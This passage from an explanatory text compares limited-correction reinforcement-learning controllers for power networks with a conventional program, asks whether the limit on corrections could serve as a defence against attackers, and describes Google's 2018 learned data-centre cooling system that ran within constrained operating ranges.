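(The middle row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) In the 2022 experiments, the whole improvement appeared to come from the smaller range, since full-sized corrections did about as well as learning the action from scratch. In the 2024 figures, more than half of it appears to come from the correction on two of the three networks. The later experiments used separate critics for power losses and voltage violations, which may explain the difference. The best range also changed, to about 60%, 60% and 30%. Designers therefore cannot reuse a good range in another version of a controller without testing it again.

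Adding a second, smaller correction increased the total improvement to between 78% and 81%. In both studies, limited corrections also made early training safer, because the conventional program kept the voltages reasonable while the policy was still learning.

None of this shows that a defensive clip improves learning. The limit applies only to the correction, so the conventional program can still move each actuator anywhere in its full range, and so can an attacker who overwrites the final command. The method could become a defence if a protected device beside each actuator recalculated the conventional action and rejected any command too far from it. The operator would then keep the full range over a day, while an attacker could move each command only a limited distance from the conventional action at any moment. The protected device would need trustworthy readings, because false ones could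 still make it calculate the wrong action.

### A limited controller in use

Google announced in 2018 that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chose actions that met the operators' safety constraints. The local control system checked each action again before carrying it out. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and acknowledged the trade-off with energy savings.

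The savings still averaged about 30% compared with the way Google had run the cooling before. That figure does not show how much the restriction reduced the savings, which would require a comparison with the same system operating in a wider range. The lack of a publicly reported attack also does not show that the limits would withstand one. The local check could catch a dangerous command that someone had altered on its way to the data centre, but it would not protect against an attacker who had taken over the local control system.
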